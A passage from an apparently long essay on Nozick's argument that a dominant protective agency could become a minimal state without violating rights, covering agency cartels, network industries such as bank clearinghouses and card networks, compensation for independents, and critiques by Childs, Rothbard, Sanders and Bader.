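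The network might also use expulsion to control its members' laws. Cowen and Sutter suggest that if two thirds of the members could expel an agency, a majority that prohibited drugs could force a more permissive agency to prohibit them too. Under Friedman's pairwise bargaining, the majority would have to pay the agency for that concession.

Cowen and Sutter are less confident that agencies could fix prices. Every member has an incentive to undercut a fixed price, others may not notice, and several might leave at once if the network tried to punish them. They speculate that a core group could eventually overcome these problems by imposing taxes, since a discount cannot win over customers who must pay anyway. Imposing taxes would take much more power than refusing to arbitrate with a newcomer, and their game does not show how the agencies would acquire it.

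### What happened in other network industries

Caplan and Stringham look for evidence in network industries before and after antitrust law. In the nineteenth century, American banks formed clearinghouses, associations through which they settled what they owed one another. According to research they cite, a clearinghouse admitted only banks with enough capital, charged them a fee, inspected their books, and fined or expelled those that broke its rules. Expulsion warned the public that a bank might not be sound. Yet Powell and Stringham report that the banks tried to use their clearinghouses to fix interest rates and failed. This fits the distinction between boycotts, since each member had its own reason to avoid an unsound bank but little reason to avoid one that merely offered better rates.

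Members could also leave. The Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a club of this kind, and some members resented its rules and its high-handedness. Discontented banks founded a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, and many of the Suffolk's clients moved to it when it opened in 1858. The cartel in the worked example broke up through the same kind of joint rebellion. A later article, *A theory of self-enforcing monetary constitutions with reference to the Suffolk System*, describes the Suffolk's arrangements between 1825 and 1858 as self-enforcing, meaning that the participants upheld them without an outside enforcer. The Suffolk Bank could not send armed men to close its rival, but a network of protective agencies might be able to, and Cowen lists this power among the reasons protection is so vulnerable to collusion.

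Credit cards give Caplan and Stringham less support. Banks in the same card network cooperate to process payments but compete for customers, and the networks also compete with one another. In 1993 Caplan had already conceded that antitrust law might explain the competition within each network, but he thought the competition between networks was uncoerced. Visa and MasterCard, however, barred their member banks from issuing cards on rival networks. In September 2003 Judge Leval, in *United States of America v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.*, upheld a ruling that these rules broke antitrust law. So the networks used the value of membership to hold back competitors, and a court had to stop them.

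The law was more tolerant of a common fee. Visa set the interchange rate, which one member bank pays another when a customer of one buys from a merchant served by the other. A payment company sued, but the trial court found that no violation had been proven, as Judge Henderson recounts in *National Bancard Corp. v. VISA, U.S.A.* Whether or not the fee was harmful, the network could set one price centrally while its members competed on others.

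One of Cowen and Sutter's two cases is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s, originally under another name, to limit violence in football. The association needed common rules and a way to identify colleges that broke them. In 1952 it adopted measures to punish members that paid their players, and when Cowen and Sutter wrote, it still limited players' compensation to tuition, room and board. A rival association existed but did not prevent this. The case is a good example of a body formed to make competition safer that later restricted competition for players. However, a college team depends on its rivals more than a protective agency does, because it cannot play a match alone.

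Their other case weakens the idea that boycotts of wrongdoers enforce themselves. Medieval merchants sometimes refused to trade with a city whose prince had seized a merchant's goods. As trade fell, each remaining merchant became more valuable to the prince, who then had good reason to treat him honestly. That made it profitable to break the boycott. Merchants needed guilds that could expel boycott-breakers, and once organised, the guilds often kept out new competitors. An outlaw agency could likewise reward agencies that broke a boycott. If it offered special treatment worth 4 to any agency that dealt with it, the loss of 3 in the worked example would become a gain of 1, and the boycott would need a network to enforce it.

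Cowen and Sutter also complain that Caplan and Stringham neglect the most obvious evidence, which is that governments exist everywhere. This suggests that stateless arrangements tend not to last, but it is weak evidence that cartels of protectors ended them, because governments may equally have begun with conquest.

### How strong a network would agencies form?

Caplan argues that industries are networks to different degrees, and that only a strong network can sustain an altruistic boycott. Credit cards are his model of a strong one, since a single bank could hardly sign up millions of shops by itself. He thinks protection would be weak on nearly every count:

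| | Credit cards | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings between firms | Constant, small and nearly identical | Infrequent, mostly local, each different |
| Shared assets | Central computer, brand and advertising | Perhaps criminal files and extradition rights |
| Business possible outside the network | Almost none | Patrols, guarding, escorts and alarms |
| Ease of monitoring a price agreement | Greater, because transactions are alike | Lower, because services vary so much |

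He thinks custom would also serve some of the network's functions, because people already broadly agree on fair trials and on compensation for the injured. He imagines perhaps ten to thirty weak networks linked by bilateral contracts.

Caplan argues persuasively that agencies would struggle to enforce a national cartel. Few criminals travel from Boston to Los Angeles to commit crimes, so agencies in the two cities would have few disputes to settle and little power over each other. But in his example, Los Angeles has about twenty agencies, which must arbitrate many conflicts with one another. Expulsion from a network there would do an agency considerable harm. This matters because Nozick predicts a single dominant power in each area, and an area may be no larger than a city.

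Shared records could also matter more than he allows. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025) describes an economic model of medieval trade in which a central institution records past dealings and judges disputes, so traders can avoid cheats without knowing everyone's history. Such a record mainly supports boycotts that traders join out of self-interest. But if every agency relied on the same record, whoever kept it could ruin an honest newcomer by listing it as an outlaw.

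Other lines of business only partly protect an expelled agency. It could go on guarding warehouses, and Caplan adds that many armed firms would remain outside any cartel of arbitrators. But to recover stolen goods from another agency's client, the expelled agency's clients would still need a ruling that other agencies respected. Few people would regard a guard service that couldn't obtain such rulings as a full substitute.

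Agencies in a network can monitor admissions more easily than prices. A secret discount is hard to spot among thousands of different contracts, but everyone can see whether a newcomer has access to the court. Agencies in one city would therefore find it easier to exclude competitors than to stop competing among themselves. The result might be a closed group whose members still competed for each other's customers. It would fall some way short of a state, but it would also be less open than the market Friedman describes.

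### Private law under antitrust rules

Moral conviction might stop the agencies from going further. Caplan notes that Cowen calls this a *deus ex machina*, a convenient rescue from outside the argument, but Caplan points out that governments depend on people's beliefs too. He says that gentle people will kill for their governments, but few would do so for an employer. Cowen doubts that businesspeople differ much from officials in temperament, and adds that a coup would be more tempting to a private network because it could keep the profits. An essay in Mises Daily also faults Cowen and Sutter for overlooking ideology, even though they use the Nazis as their example of harmful cooperation. Beliefs can evidently support a takeover as well as prevent one, so they aren't a reliable safeguard.

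The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, tries to avoid relying on the agencies' restraint. He agrees with Friedman that outlaw agencies would probably lose customers even if the others coordinated little, and with Caplan that there is room for optimism about weak networks. But he argues that severe collusion could do enormous harm and that the benefits of fully private law are uncertain, so even a small chance of such collusion would put most people off. He proposes keeping private enforcement, private courts and a choice of laws, but having a central government apply antitrust rules to them. The same government would defend the country against invasion, because he thinks the two tasks have a lot in common.

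This would preserve much of what Friedman wants, including competition over law itself. It would also address Cowen's worry about newcomers, because the government could order a network to arbitrate with them, much as the American courts opened up the card networks. But to enforce such an order, the government would have to be stronger than any group of agencies likely to defy it. If six of ten equally strong agencies formed a cartel, the government would need to defeat all six, perhaps with the help of the other four. A government that strong could impose its decisions on everyone in the area, so it would hold the position of Nozick's dominant agency even if it left policing and ordinary trials to the agencies.

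Nobody would then be strong enough to stop the enforcer from joining a cartel or taking over the agencies' business. Hanson thinks public opinion might keep the government to defence and antitrust if people regarded these as its only legitimate functions. He adds that good experience of the arrangement could make this opinion stable. But he accepts that if opinion always drifts towards wider government, any arrangement will end up with a government roughly like today's. He thinks this applies even to fully private law, where agencies could turn into governments if enough customers wanted it.

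Citizens who tried to hold the enforcer to its limits would face the problem Caplan identified in altruistic boycotts. All of them would gain if the enforcer backed down, but each would prefer that others took the risk of resisting. Elections reduce that risk, just as a vote makes it easier for a network to expel a member, but only while the enforcer accepts the result.

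## May a dominant agency stop others enforcing their own rights, and what does it owe them?

Even where one agency is far stronger than any other, a few people may remain independent, judging and punishing for themselves. In *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, the philosopher John Sanders imagines an independent whose porcelain rocking chair goes missing. He identifies thieves by reading tea leaves, a method he considers perfectly reliable. If he concludes that a client of the dominant agency took the chair, the agency will want to stop him from acting on that conclusion.

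If everyone may punish an offender, as Locke held, an independent seems to have as much right to act as the agency does. Nozick argues that the agency may still stop him but must then protect him against its own clients. The ban makes the agency an ultraminimal state, and extending protection to independents makes it a minimal state. Nozick's argument requires that neither step violate anyone's rights.

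### Why not let him act and pay for his mistakes?

The agency could let the tea-leaf reader punish people and make him compensate anyone he punished wrongly. Nozick calls compensation full if it leaves the victim as well off, in the victim's own eyes, as he would otherwise have been. But Nozick thinks even full compensation is not enough for acts that people fear. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person lucky. If a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he would spend the month in dread. A warning that someone might take his car and pay for it would not trouble him in the same way. The stranger could pay the people he injured for their fear as well as their injuries, but those who worried and escaped injury would get nothing.

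Nozick thinks the agency may stop someone who decides whom to punish by reading tea leaves, even if he does so only once every ten years. Fear explains why the agency may stop someone who does this regularly, but it doesn't explain the rare case, because someone who did it so seldom would frighten hardly anyone.

The agency also cannot justify its ban by adding up small risks. Suppose there are 500 independents, and each has one chance in 100,000 of wrongly punishing a particular client this year. Together they expose him to a risk of about 1 in 200. But an agency has only the rights that its clients transferred to it, and no client had the right to choose which of the 500 may carry on. The independents could ration private punishment among themselves, perhaps by lottery, but each would do best to stay out of the scheme while the others cut back. A ban on risky AI development would face the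 same problem if the danger came from many small projects.

### When the tea leaves name the right person

Nozick therefore needs an objection to the independent's method itself, and he offers two versions. The simpler is that people have procedural rights, including a right not to be punished under an unreliable or unfair procedure. A client could transfer this right to his agency, which would then enforce it for him.

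Such a right is hard to define. It cannot be a right to the procedure least likely to convict the innocent, because adding a roulette wheel that freed nine out of ten of those convicted would make any procedure safer for the innocent, but would also free most of the guilty. Everyone has to weigh the danger of wrongful punishment against the danger of crime, and sensible people will weigh them differently. Nozick concludes that people must tolerate procedures roughly as safe as their own and may forbid only much riskier ones. He also questions what complaint a guilty man would have about being convicted by tea leaves, since he deserves the punishment.

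Nozick's second version relies on an epistemic principle, about what a person must know before he acts, rather than on procedural rights. If someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless a certain condition holds, he may not do it until he has ascertained, from the best feasible position for finding out, that the condition holds. Punishing someone violates his rights unless he is guilty, so anyone who wants to punish must first establish guilt as well as he feasibly can.

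Suppose ten people could have taken the chair and reading the leaves amounts to picking one of them at random. If the owner picks the thief and punishes him, he has still run a nine-in-ten risk of punishing an innocent person. Nozick compares this to playing Russian roulette on someone and hitting an empty chamber. The owner hasn't violated the thief's rights, but he has done wrong, and Nozick thinks the agency may punish the owner for it. Nozick is more lenient about acts that people don't fear, such as taking compensation. If the owner took only fair compensation from the real thief, the agency would let him keep it, but if he took it from an innocent person, he would have to compensate that person fully.

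Suppose someone uses a bad method to judge another person guilty, but sincerely believes the verdict, turns out to be right and punishes the guilty person no more than he deserves. Sanders doubts that the punisher should suffer for having used that method. He does seem less blameworthy than an ordinary aggressor. But his sincerity doesn't protect the other nine suspects, so the objection is stronger against punishing him afterwards than against stopping him beforehand. Nozick's argument mainly requires that the agency be allowed to stop him.

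Sanders also thinks Nozick should have said more about armed guards and strong locks, which might make clients safe enough without any ban. These would work well against burglars, but a guard who turns away an independent trying to punish a client has the same effect as a ban, because the independent still cannot enforce his rights.

When the agency doesn't know how reliable an independent's method is, Nozick lets it protect its client while it investigates. If it finds the client guilty, it must let the independent proceed and compensate them for the delay. It can recover the cost from the client who falsely claimed to be innocent.

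### A right that only the strongest can use

The tea-leaf reader also has a right to resist unreliable punishment, and he may think the agency is the dangerous one. In Sanders's example, he checks some of the agency's verdicts against the leaves and concludes that most are wrong. He regards the agency's investigations and lengthy court hearings as superstition, and he worries that they will one day convict him.

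Suppose a man who enforces his own rights, a neighbour who trusts only confessions, and the dominant agency all try to stop unreliable punishment. Each may stop the others if it is right that their methods are unreliable. The right to stop unreliable punishment therefore includes a right to stop people who use that same right wrongly. If each thinks the others are mistaken, the agency will decide, because only it can overpower the rest. Nozick thus derives a de facto monopoly from a right that everyone holds. The monopoly also helps the agency sell its services, because it alone can promise customers that they will face only procedures it has approved.

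Independents therefore have the same right to ban the agency's procedures as it has to ban theirs, but their ban will have no effect. Nozick denies that this makes might right. The right covers only procedures that really are defective, so an agency that wrongly condemns a sound one violates its user's rights, however strong the agency is. The epistemic principle also binds the agency, which may punish the tea-leaf reader only if it has ascertained, from the best feasible position, that his method is unreliable.

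A dominant agency also may not punish people merely for using a procedure it has not approved in advance, because no individual has such a right to pass on to it. If individuals did, a criminal could refuse to approve any procedure and then punish everyone who tried to punish him. But the agency may publish a list of the procedures it trusts, and Nozick remarks that only a brave person would use one not on the list. In practice, the list would come close to a system of licences.

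Nozick's best answer to why the strongest party should be the judge is that no neutral alternative may exist. Two groups that each think the other's courts dangerous may also disagree about every method of settling that dispute. A state, he adds, faces the same problem, because nothing guarantees that its citizens will accept its courts as fair. This shows that the agency may be no worse a judge than anyone else, but not that it is impartial. Nozick himself expects it to tend strongly to reject other people's procedures, and even its own procedures when others run them. It would also have a financial motive to reject them, since an independent who may no longer protect himself needs to buy protection, and the agency is the only firm that can protect him effectively from its clients.

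Sanders denies that the agency has even a de facto monopoly. Independents can still punish one another, and an independent who uses the agency's procedure must be free to punish a client. This is a fair objection to Nozick's claim that the agency alone will exercise the right, but the exceptions may be few. If 5 percent of the population are independents and everyone is equally likely to have a dispute with anyone else, only one dispute in 400 is between two independents, and the agency can make the final decision in all the others.

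The argument is also limited to uncertainty about facts, such as who took the chair. Two people can agree on who copied a book and still disagree about whether copying it wronged the author. Nozick notes that libertarians disagree about copyright, and that two libertarian agencies might fight over it. His case against unreliable procedures would not justify the agency in imposing its view of copyright on an independent who had the facts right, although the agency would be strong enough to do so.

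### How far could such bans go?

Even if danger to its clients can justify a ban, Nozick argues that the agency may not forbid people to join a rival on the grounds that a stronger rival could one day attack it. Joining a rival harms nobody unless its members later decide to do wrong, whereas using tea leaves to decide whom to punish is dangerous without any further decision. For the same reason, independents may not forbid their neighbours to join the dominant agency, even though each new client leaves the independents weaker.

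In Mises Daily, Rothbard objects to using force against people because of the risks they create, and warns that once this is allowed there is hardly any limit to it. But he would also need to set a limit on risk, because allowing force only after an injury would permit Russian roulette until someone was shot. Banning every risk would forbid most of ordinary life, including driving and mining, which endanger bystanders. Nozick concedes that the natural-rights tradition offers no principled way to decide how much risk is too much.

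Rothbard's warning applies most strongly to preventive detention, locking up someone who has committed no crime because he seems likely to commit one. Nozick says that if this is unjust, the reason cannot be that the person might have turned out to be harmless, since the same is true of the independents. His main check on such bans is that those who impose one must compensate the people it disadvantages. He expects them to drop the ban if compensation costs more than their extra safety is worth.

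### What the independent receives

Nozick explains the payment with the example of an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. He might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can know this in advance, and Nozick sees no reason why he should bear the whole burden of that uncertainty. Under the principle of compensation, people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate those they forbid for the disadvantage. A disadvantage here means being worse off than people normally are. Nothing is owed to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on his neighbours, or to a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones.

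The book gives no figures, but suppose taxis cost the epileptic $3,000 a year and running his own car would have cost him $2,000. Under the rule, those who forbid him to drive owe him $1,000 a year, because he can put the $2,000 he saves on the car towards taxis.

Protection works similarly, except that the agency also considers how much the independent can afford. Suppose its cheapest policy costs $500 a year, enforcing his own rights would have cost him $50, and he can comfortably spare another $100. The agency then supplies $500 − $50 − $100 = $350, and he pays the remaining $150. If he could comfortably spare another $450, the agency would supply nothing. Only money he would have spent on enforcement is deducted, not time. If he had protected himself only by giving up his evenings, the ban would free his evenings but leave him no extra cash for a premium, so the agency would have to supply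 $400.

The agency's clients bear this cost, because the ban is for their benefit. If there are 9,500 clients and 500 independents who each need $350, the total is $175,000, or about $18 per client. Nozick notes that the agency could also sell a cheaper policy that covered theft and assault but not private punishment. Holders of that policy would owe the independents nothing.

Nozick expects the agency to provide protection rather than cash. It could instead leave independents defenceless and compensate them each time a client wronged them, but he thinks this would cost more. If it were cheaper, he argues, clients would have saved their premiums and insured one another against losses instead of buying protection. The agency would usually get its $350 back at once as part of the price of a policy. The independent may also refuse to pay his $150 and go without a policy.

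Sanders points out that this falls well short of protecting everyone:

| Victim | Wrongdoer | What the agency owes the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Anyone | The protection he has bought |
| Independent whose procedure the agency forbids | Client | Protection, at a reduced price if he cannot comfortably afford it |
| Independent whose procedure the agency accepts | Client | Nothing, since he may enforce his own rights |
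| Any independent | Another independent | Nothing |

Nozick could reply to the last line that a state may also stay out of a quarrel if everyone involved prefers to settle it another way. But an independent robbed by another independent may badly want help, and the agency is free to refuse him. Nozick's conclusion therefore depends on there being very few independents left.

### Why he gets less than he would ask for

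Suppose the independent would not give up enforcing his own rights for less than $2,000 a year, while the clients would pay up to $3,000 to be safe from him. If they had to bargain for his consent, they would settle between those figures. Full compensation would be $2,000. Under the principle of compensation he gets $350, which leaves him at least $1,650 a year worse off by his own reckoning.

Nozick defends this by distinguishing productive exchanges from unproductive ones. A baker's customers are better off than if he had never existed, but a blackmailer's victim is not, because he buys only relief from a threat the blackmailer created. Nozick would let a writer who had found out something damaging about a person charge him for leaving it out of a book, but only as much as she would lose in royalties. The clients likewise gain nothing from the independent except relief from the danger he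 poses, so he may not charge them whatever their safety is worth to them.

This is a good reason to refuse him a share of the clients' gain, and so to pay him $2,000 rather than $3,000. It doesn't explain why he should get only $350, since the author in the example recovers everything she gives up. Nozick bases the lower figure on his claim that people may demand compensation for a ban on risky activities only if the ban leaves them worse placed than others. Anyone who thinks the independent had a right to punish thieves will find this claim hard to accept.

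It also makes cost less of a deterrent to bans than it is supposed to be. If the clients valued their extra safety at only $1,000, the ban would cost the independent more than it benefited the clients. The clients would still impose it, because they would have to pay only $350.

Rothbard denies that paying for a violation of rights makes it acceptable. He adds in Mises Daily that Nozick's account would fail if even one fervent anarchist were so distressed by the rise of a state that nothing could compensate him. This objection would succeed if the agency owed full compensation. Nozick can answer that it owes the anarchist only enough to remove his practical disadvantage, which doesn't include his distress. But Nozick has no worked-out theory of disadvantage, as he admits and Sanders complains, so it is unclear why losing the means to defend oneself should count as a disadvantage while losing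 one's independence should not.

Nozick also considers a more general objection: either the agency has a right to ban private punishment and owes nothing, or it has no such right and should stop. He answers that it may have the right only if it compensates the people it stops. A conditional right is not contradictory, but the agency also decides whether it has met the condition, because nobody else is strong enough to make it pay more.

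### Would clients leave to get protection cheaply?

If independents pay $150 for protection that costs clients $500, some clients may be tempted to leave. Nozick thinks few would, because only people who could not comfortably afford a policy get any help, and a subsidised independent is not protected against other independents. As more people leave, each of them faces more people they have no protection against, which makes being a full client more attractive.

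The last of these deterrents is weakest when almost everyone is still a client. If 5 percent of the population are independents, someone who leaves loses protection against only one person in twenty. A client who can spare just $100 may accept that loss to save $350 a year. He would also qualify only if the agency forbids his procedure, which gives him a reason to adopt a forbidden one, such as reading tea leaves. The means test is therefore the more important safeguard, and it works only if most people can easily afford protection.

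According to Sanders, the libertarian writer Roy Childs argued against Nozick in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977) that a new agency could copy the dominant agency's procedures exactly, leaving the dominant agency no grounds for banning them. The new agency could charge less because it would not have to pay for the independents' protection. Clients would move to it, and the dominant agency would lose its position because of the duty that was supposed to make it a minimal state.

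Nozick can reply with his distinction between policies. If the newcomer also stops independents from punishing its clients, its clients owe the same compensation. If it doesn't, its policy is cheaper because it offers less. The saving may also be too small to matter. In the example it is $18 a year, while choosing a weaker agency could cost about $100 a year, even for someone who seldom had disputes. But if a fifth of the population needed the subsidy, the subsidy would cost each remaining client nearly $88, and the newcomer's offer would be much more tempting.

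The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2013), in *La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo*, defends Nozick against Childs on grounds of efficiency. He treats security as a public good and the rise of the state as a Paretian process, in which some people gain and nobody loses. The process isn't Paretian if an independent ends up $1,650 a year worse off. Treating security as a public good may show why one agency would serve everybody better than several, but each client would still save money by moving to a cheaper agency.

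Childs's point is most troubling if the newcomer ignores its duty to compensate the independents. An agency that paid would then lose customers to one that didn't, and Nozick concedes that he would be more confident if agencies had some reason to pay besides duty. The agencies could create such a reason by refusing to arbitrate with any firm that didn't contribute, but that would raise Cowen's collusion dilemma again.

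## Is a monopoly legitimate if nobody chose it?

In Nozick's account, if the dominant agency compensates the independents as it should, it becomes a state that nobody planned or voted for. Locke thought people could set up a civil society only by agreeing to it. Nozick disagrees, and he thinks Locke was also wrong to suppose that money began with "mutual consent".

### Patterns that nobody planned

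Under barter, a shoemaker who wants bread has to find a baker who wants shoes. He can save time by accepting something most people want, such as silver. Even if he has no use for it, he can probably exchange it for bread later. The more people accept silver, the safer it is for others to accept it, and middlemen looking for a profit speed this up. People come to use goods that last, divide easily and are easy to carry as money, without meeting to choose a currency.

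Nozick calls this an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith's phrase. It shows how a pattern that looks designed arose without anyone intending it. He thinks we learn more from such explanations than from those that appeal to design, because they don't rely on the idea they are meant to explain. If people created money because they wanted money, we would still have to ask where they got the idea. In his account of the state, people want only protection, and none of them needs to have thought of a state.

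Another of his examples, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, has a less happy result. In a simple version with two groups, everyone wants at least 55 percent of their neighbourhood to belong to their own group. Nobody wants complete segregation, but the two groups cannot both make up 55 percent of the same neighbourhood, so at least one is dissatisfied in any mixed area. If the split is 60 to 40, for example, the smaller group moves out. Everyone is content to stay only in neighbourhoods with a single group.

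Money and segregation both arise because people adjust to those around them, and each adjustment changes the situation for someone else. Nozick calls this an equilibrium process. A filtering process instead removes whatever doesn't fit the pattern. Nozick cites the economist Armen Alchian, who argued that competition could fill a market with profitable firms even if their owners had picked their methods at random, because the unprofitable firms would close. A filter can explain why all the surviving firms are profitable without explaining how any one of them became profitable.

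Nozick's market for protection seems to involve both adjustment and filtering. Clients adjust by leaving an agency that loses its battles, and the agency then closes, so the winning agencies remain. This filter removes an unjust agency only if its injustice makes it lose, perhaps by driving away clients or uniting the other agencies against it. Nozick assumes that the agencies act in good faith, but the filter gives no further reason to expect good faith from the winner.

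A hidden-hand explanation is the opposite of an invisible-hand explanation. It attributes apparently unconnected facts to somebody's design, as conspiracy theories do. Suppose ten small agencies close in one year. Their clients may each have decided to join a stronger firm, or the strongest firm may have bribed arbitrators to rule against all ten. Either way there are ten fewer competitors, so we can't tell from the monopoly alone whether anyone was wronged as it formed.

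### Choosing an agency and choosing a monopoly

Even if nobody planned the monopoly, the clients may not like it. Bader, in *Counterfactual justifications of the state*, points out that choices can be rational for each person and still leave everyone worse off. He quotes the philosopher David Miller, who observes that people may each have reason to join the largest agency without having reason to welcome its dominance.

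Suppose two agencies are evenly matched, so everyone wins half of their disputes. One then gains an edge worth $100 a year to each of its clients, and the other agency's clients move to it. Once everyone has joined, everyone wins half of their disputes again, and the $100 advantage is gone. If the agency then raises its annual fee by $150 because its clients have nowhere else to go, they are all $150 a year worse off than at the start, even though it was reasonable for each person to switch. Under a social contract, people would have voted on the monopoly itself and could have rejected it.

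Rothbard complains in Mises Daily that Nozick offers these clients no compensation when the agency shuts out competitors, although they lose the chance to switch and a check on the agency's conduct. They also have no vote. Childs notes in *La mano invisible devuelve el golpe* (1998), the Spanish translation of his article on Nozick, that the resulting state is still a private company. He contrasts it with the limited government favoured by the novelist Ayn Rand, which he describes as a consumers' cooperative whose members can all vote.

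Nozick can reply that nobody has a right to other people's custom. A client who wanted the second agency to survive could have stayed with it, but he had no right to demand that his neighbours stay too. This is a good defence of how the dominant agency won its customers, but it doesn't cover how the agency uses its strength afterwards.

### What a possible history can prove

Nozick says that a thief isn't entitled to his loot just because his victims could have given it to him, so it is puzzling that he tries to justify the state by describing how one could have arisen. The philosopher John Simmons remarks, in a passage that Bader quotes, that this "might seem a complete non sequitur".

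Rothbard holds that every state whose origins we know began in violence and conquest, and he quotes Thomas Paine's description of the first king as the "principal ruffian of some restless gang". He argues that anyone who accepts Nozick's principles should favor abolishing all existing states and waiting to see whether the invisible hand produces a new one. He adds that even a state founded by universal agreement would have no claim on people now, because nobody can sign away his own basic rights, let alone those of his descendants.

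Paine's pamphlet is poor evidence for a claim about every known state, but Nozick doesn't need to dispute the history. Davidson (2014), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also considers it clear that no state arose the way Nozick describes, but recognises that Nozick never offered his account as history. The important question is whether an imaginary history can refute anything anarchists believe.

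Nozick's story can certainly refute strong anarchism, Warren's name for the claim that every possible state violates rights. But *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) points out a much quicker way to do that. If every adult in a territory, well informed and thinking clearly, agrees to have a state, that state wrongs none of them, even if it does far more than protect them. Rothbard and his allies held a weaker view, moderate anarchism, which says only that a state is illegitimate unless everyone whose rights it would otherwise violate has consented. Nozick needs his longer story to answer them, because in it a state arises even though some people never consent. One permissible way for that to happen would be enough to prove moderate anarchism false.

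Warren doesn't think Nozick has found one. He would allow force against a person who has begun an aggressive act, such as a robber entering a house with a gun, but not against people who merely make harm more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. He thinks Nozick's ban on risky enforcement blurs this distinction. However, an independent on his way to punish a suspect he picked by reading tea leaves seems closer to the armed robber than to the robbers at dinner. Warren's objection is stronger against a general ban that the agency announces before anyone has acted.

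Even if a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights, that would not show that it is especially desirable. Later in his book, Nozick imagines people selling shares in themselves until everyone owns a small part of everyone else. The shareholders vote on how all of them must live, and the result is a democratic state with very wide powers. No step violates anyone's rights. Nozick means this state to look unattractive, so he accepts that people can reach a bad arrangement by permissible steps.

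### From "could" to "would"

Bader connects the imaginary history with real states through Nozick's theory of property. In that theory, a person is entitled to what he acquired justly, and correcting an injustice depends on what would have happened without it. A stolen car goes back to its owner because he would still have it if nobody had stolen it. Real states have violated rights, so Bader thinks we should ask which institutions people would have had otherwise. If they would have had a minimal state, setting one up corrects the injustice as far as institutions are concerned, though individuals may still have claims for what they lost. This would also explain why Nozick doesn't simply imagine a unanimous contract, since Bader argues that the invisible-hand story is the closest history to our own in which states violate nobody's rights.

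This is the best answer to the comparison with the thief, but it makes the moral argument depend on a prediction. The argument now requires that competing agencies would give way to one, not just that they could. Warren accepts that they could, but he thinks stalemates or stable markets are more likely. He relies here mainly on Rothbard, whose examples come mostly from markets with a state in the background, but Nozick's spiral also depends on conditions that might not have held.

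Uncertainty is also harder to handle with institutions than with property. Nozick allows an estimate of what might have happened to determine a victim's compensation. If the victim would have had a 60 percent chance of having $1,000, he could be given $600. But if one agency would have had a 60 percent chance of prevailing, it can't be given 60 percent of a monopoly. Bader avoids the problem by assuming, for simplicity, that there is a single answer to what would have happened. Even if that answer is the minimal state, existing governments would have to give up most of what they do before the argument applied to them.

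Lind argues in *The Failure of Nozick's Invisible-Hand Justification of the Political State* that Nozick's account changes its assumptions about people halfway through. At the beginning, people need protective agencies because they exaggerate their injuries, take too much in revenge and can't trust each other to stop. At the end, the agency's members compensate the independents because people generally do what morality requires. Lind thinks people that decent would have few feuds and would see any protective agency as a threat to a fairly good life, while less decent people would not pay the compensation.

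The first half of this objection is hasty, because a few bad disputes could be enough to make decent people buy protection, just as a few fires are enough to make them insure their houses. The second half is harder to answer. People who favour themselves when judging a neighbour's debt will probably do the same when deciding what their agency owes an outsider. Childs similarly complains that Nozick relies on people's sense of duty when discussing the state but not when discussing competing agencies. Davidson adds that monopolies don't normally serve people who aren't their customers.

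### When the agency forbids other procedures

Childs had put the basic problem to Ayn Rand in an open letter in 1969. Rand held that nobody may initiate force, but she also favoured a minimal state. Suppose, Childs wrote, that a citizen sets up a service that competes with the state's courts or police. If the state closes the service, it has initiated force, and if it leaves the service alone, it has no monopoly and is just another competitor. According to Warren, Rand responded by cancelling his subscription to her newsletter. Nozick's argument from risk is in effect an attempted answer to the letter, since it gives the agency a reason to stop some competitors without being an aggressor.

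But the agency's managers then have to decide to stop the independents. Childs says Nozick's invisible hand is very visible at this stage, and is in fact an iron fist. Rothbard agrees, and says the same of the later decision to protect the independents.

The trader who accepts silver also acts deliberately. An invisible-hand explanation requires only that people don't aim at the overall pattern, and the agency's managers may be thinking only of their clients' safety. So Nozick can still say that nobody set out to create a state. But one trader has almost no effect on whether silver becomes money, while the agency's announcement changes everyone's position at once. Its managers would know that nobody else could make such a ban effective, so they should expect to end up with a monopoly. Even if they didn't want it, they can't disclaim responsibility for it by saying that it just happened.

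This weakens the explanation more than the moral claim, since whether an outcome was intended doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. The moral question is what the agency may do once it is dominant. Bader, in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*, argues that such an agency may be entitled to use force even though it has no authority and nobody has a duty to obey it. It could stop a burglar, because anyone may do that. But if it ordered everybody to be home by ten o'clock, nobody would have to obey merely because the agency had said so. Bader thinks such a duty cannot plausibly arise without consent.

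Childs also thinks that agencies can produce a legal system without producing a state. As they settle cases, set precedents and make agreements, they create a body of law that none of them planned. He calls this a market legal system, as opposed to one that a state designs and imposes. He therefore accepts that an invisible hand is at work in Nozick's third case, where evenly matched agencies agree on common courts, but denies that it produces a state.

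### Childs's route back to anarchy

Childs then uses Nozick's own method against him. The cheaper agency that copies the state's procedures is only the start of a story in which the minimal state dissolves:

1. The newcomer lets the state watch its trials. If the state still considers the newcomer's procedures too risky, it must say the same of its own.
2. The newcomer undercuts the state, which has to pay for watching it as well as for compensating independents.
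3. Under this pressure, the state stops paying compensation, and so becomes an ultraminimal state again. The people it had been compensating then join the newcomer.
4. More agencies enter and build up good records. The state stops watching them and makes cheaper agreements with them instead, which leaves it as merely the dominant agency.
5. Having become inefficient without competition, it loses customers until it is one agency among many.

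Childs claims that none of these steps violates anyone's rights, but the third does if the state stops compensating people while still forbidding them to enforce their own rights. He could fix the argument by having all of them join the newcomer before the compensation stops, since the state owes nothing to people whose procedures it accepts.

The newcomer must also survive its early disputes with a much stronger rival. It can do this if the state respects any verdict that comes from a reliable procedure. But if the original agencies had respected each other's verdicts in the same way, clients would have had little reason to crowd into the strongest one. Childs's argument that the state would give way to competing agencies again therefore conflicts with Nozick's account of how the state arose, which requires that strength settle disputes.

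If each route is possible under the right conditions, a society might alternate between them. The minimal state would not be illegitimate merely because it might not last. But a cycle would be awkward for Bader's defence, because the institutions people would have had by now could depend on which stage of the cycle they had reached.

### Customers and bystanders in AI

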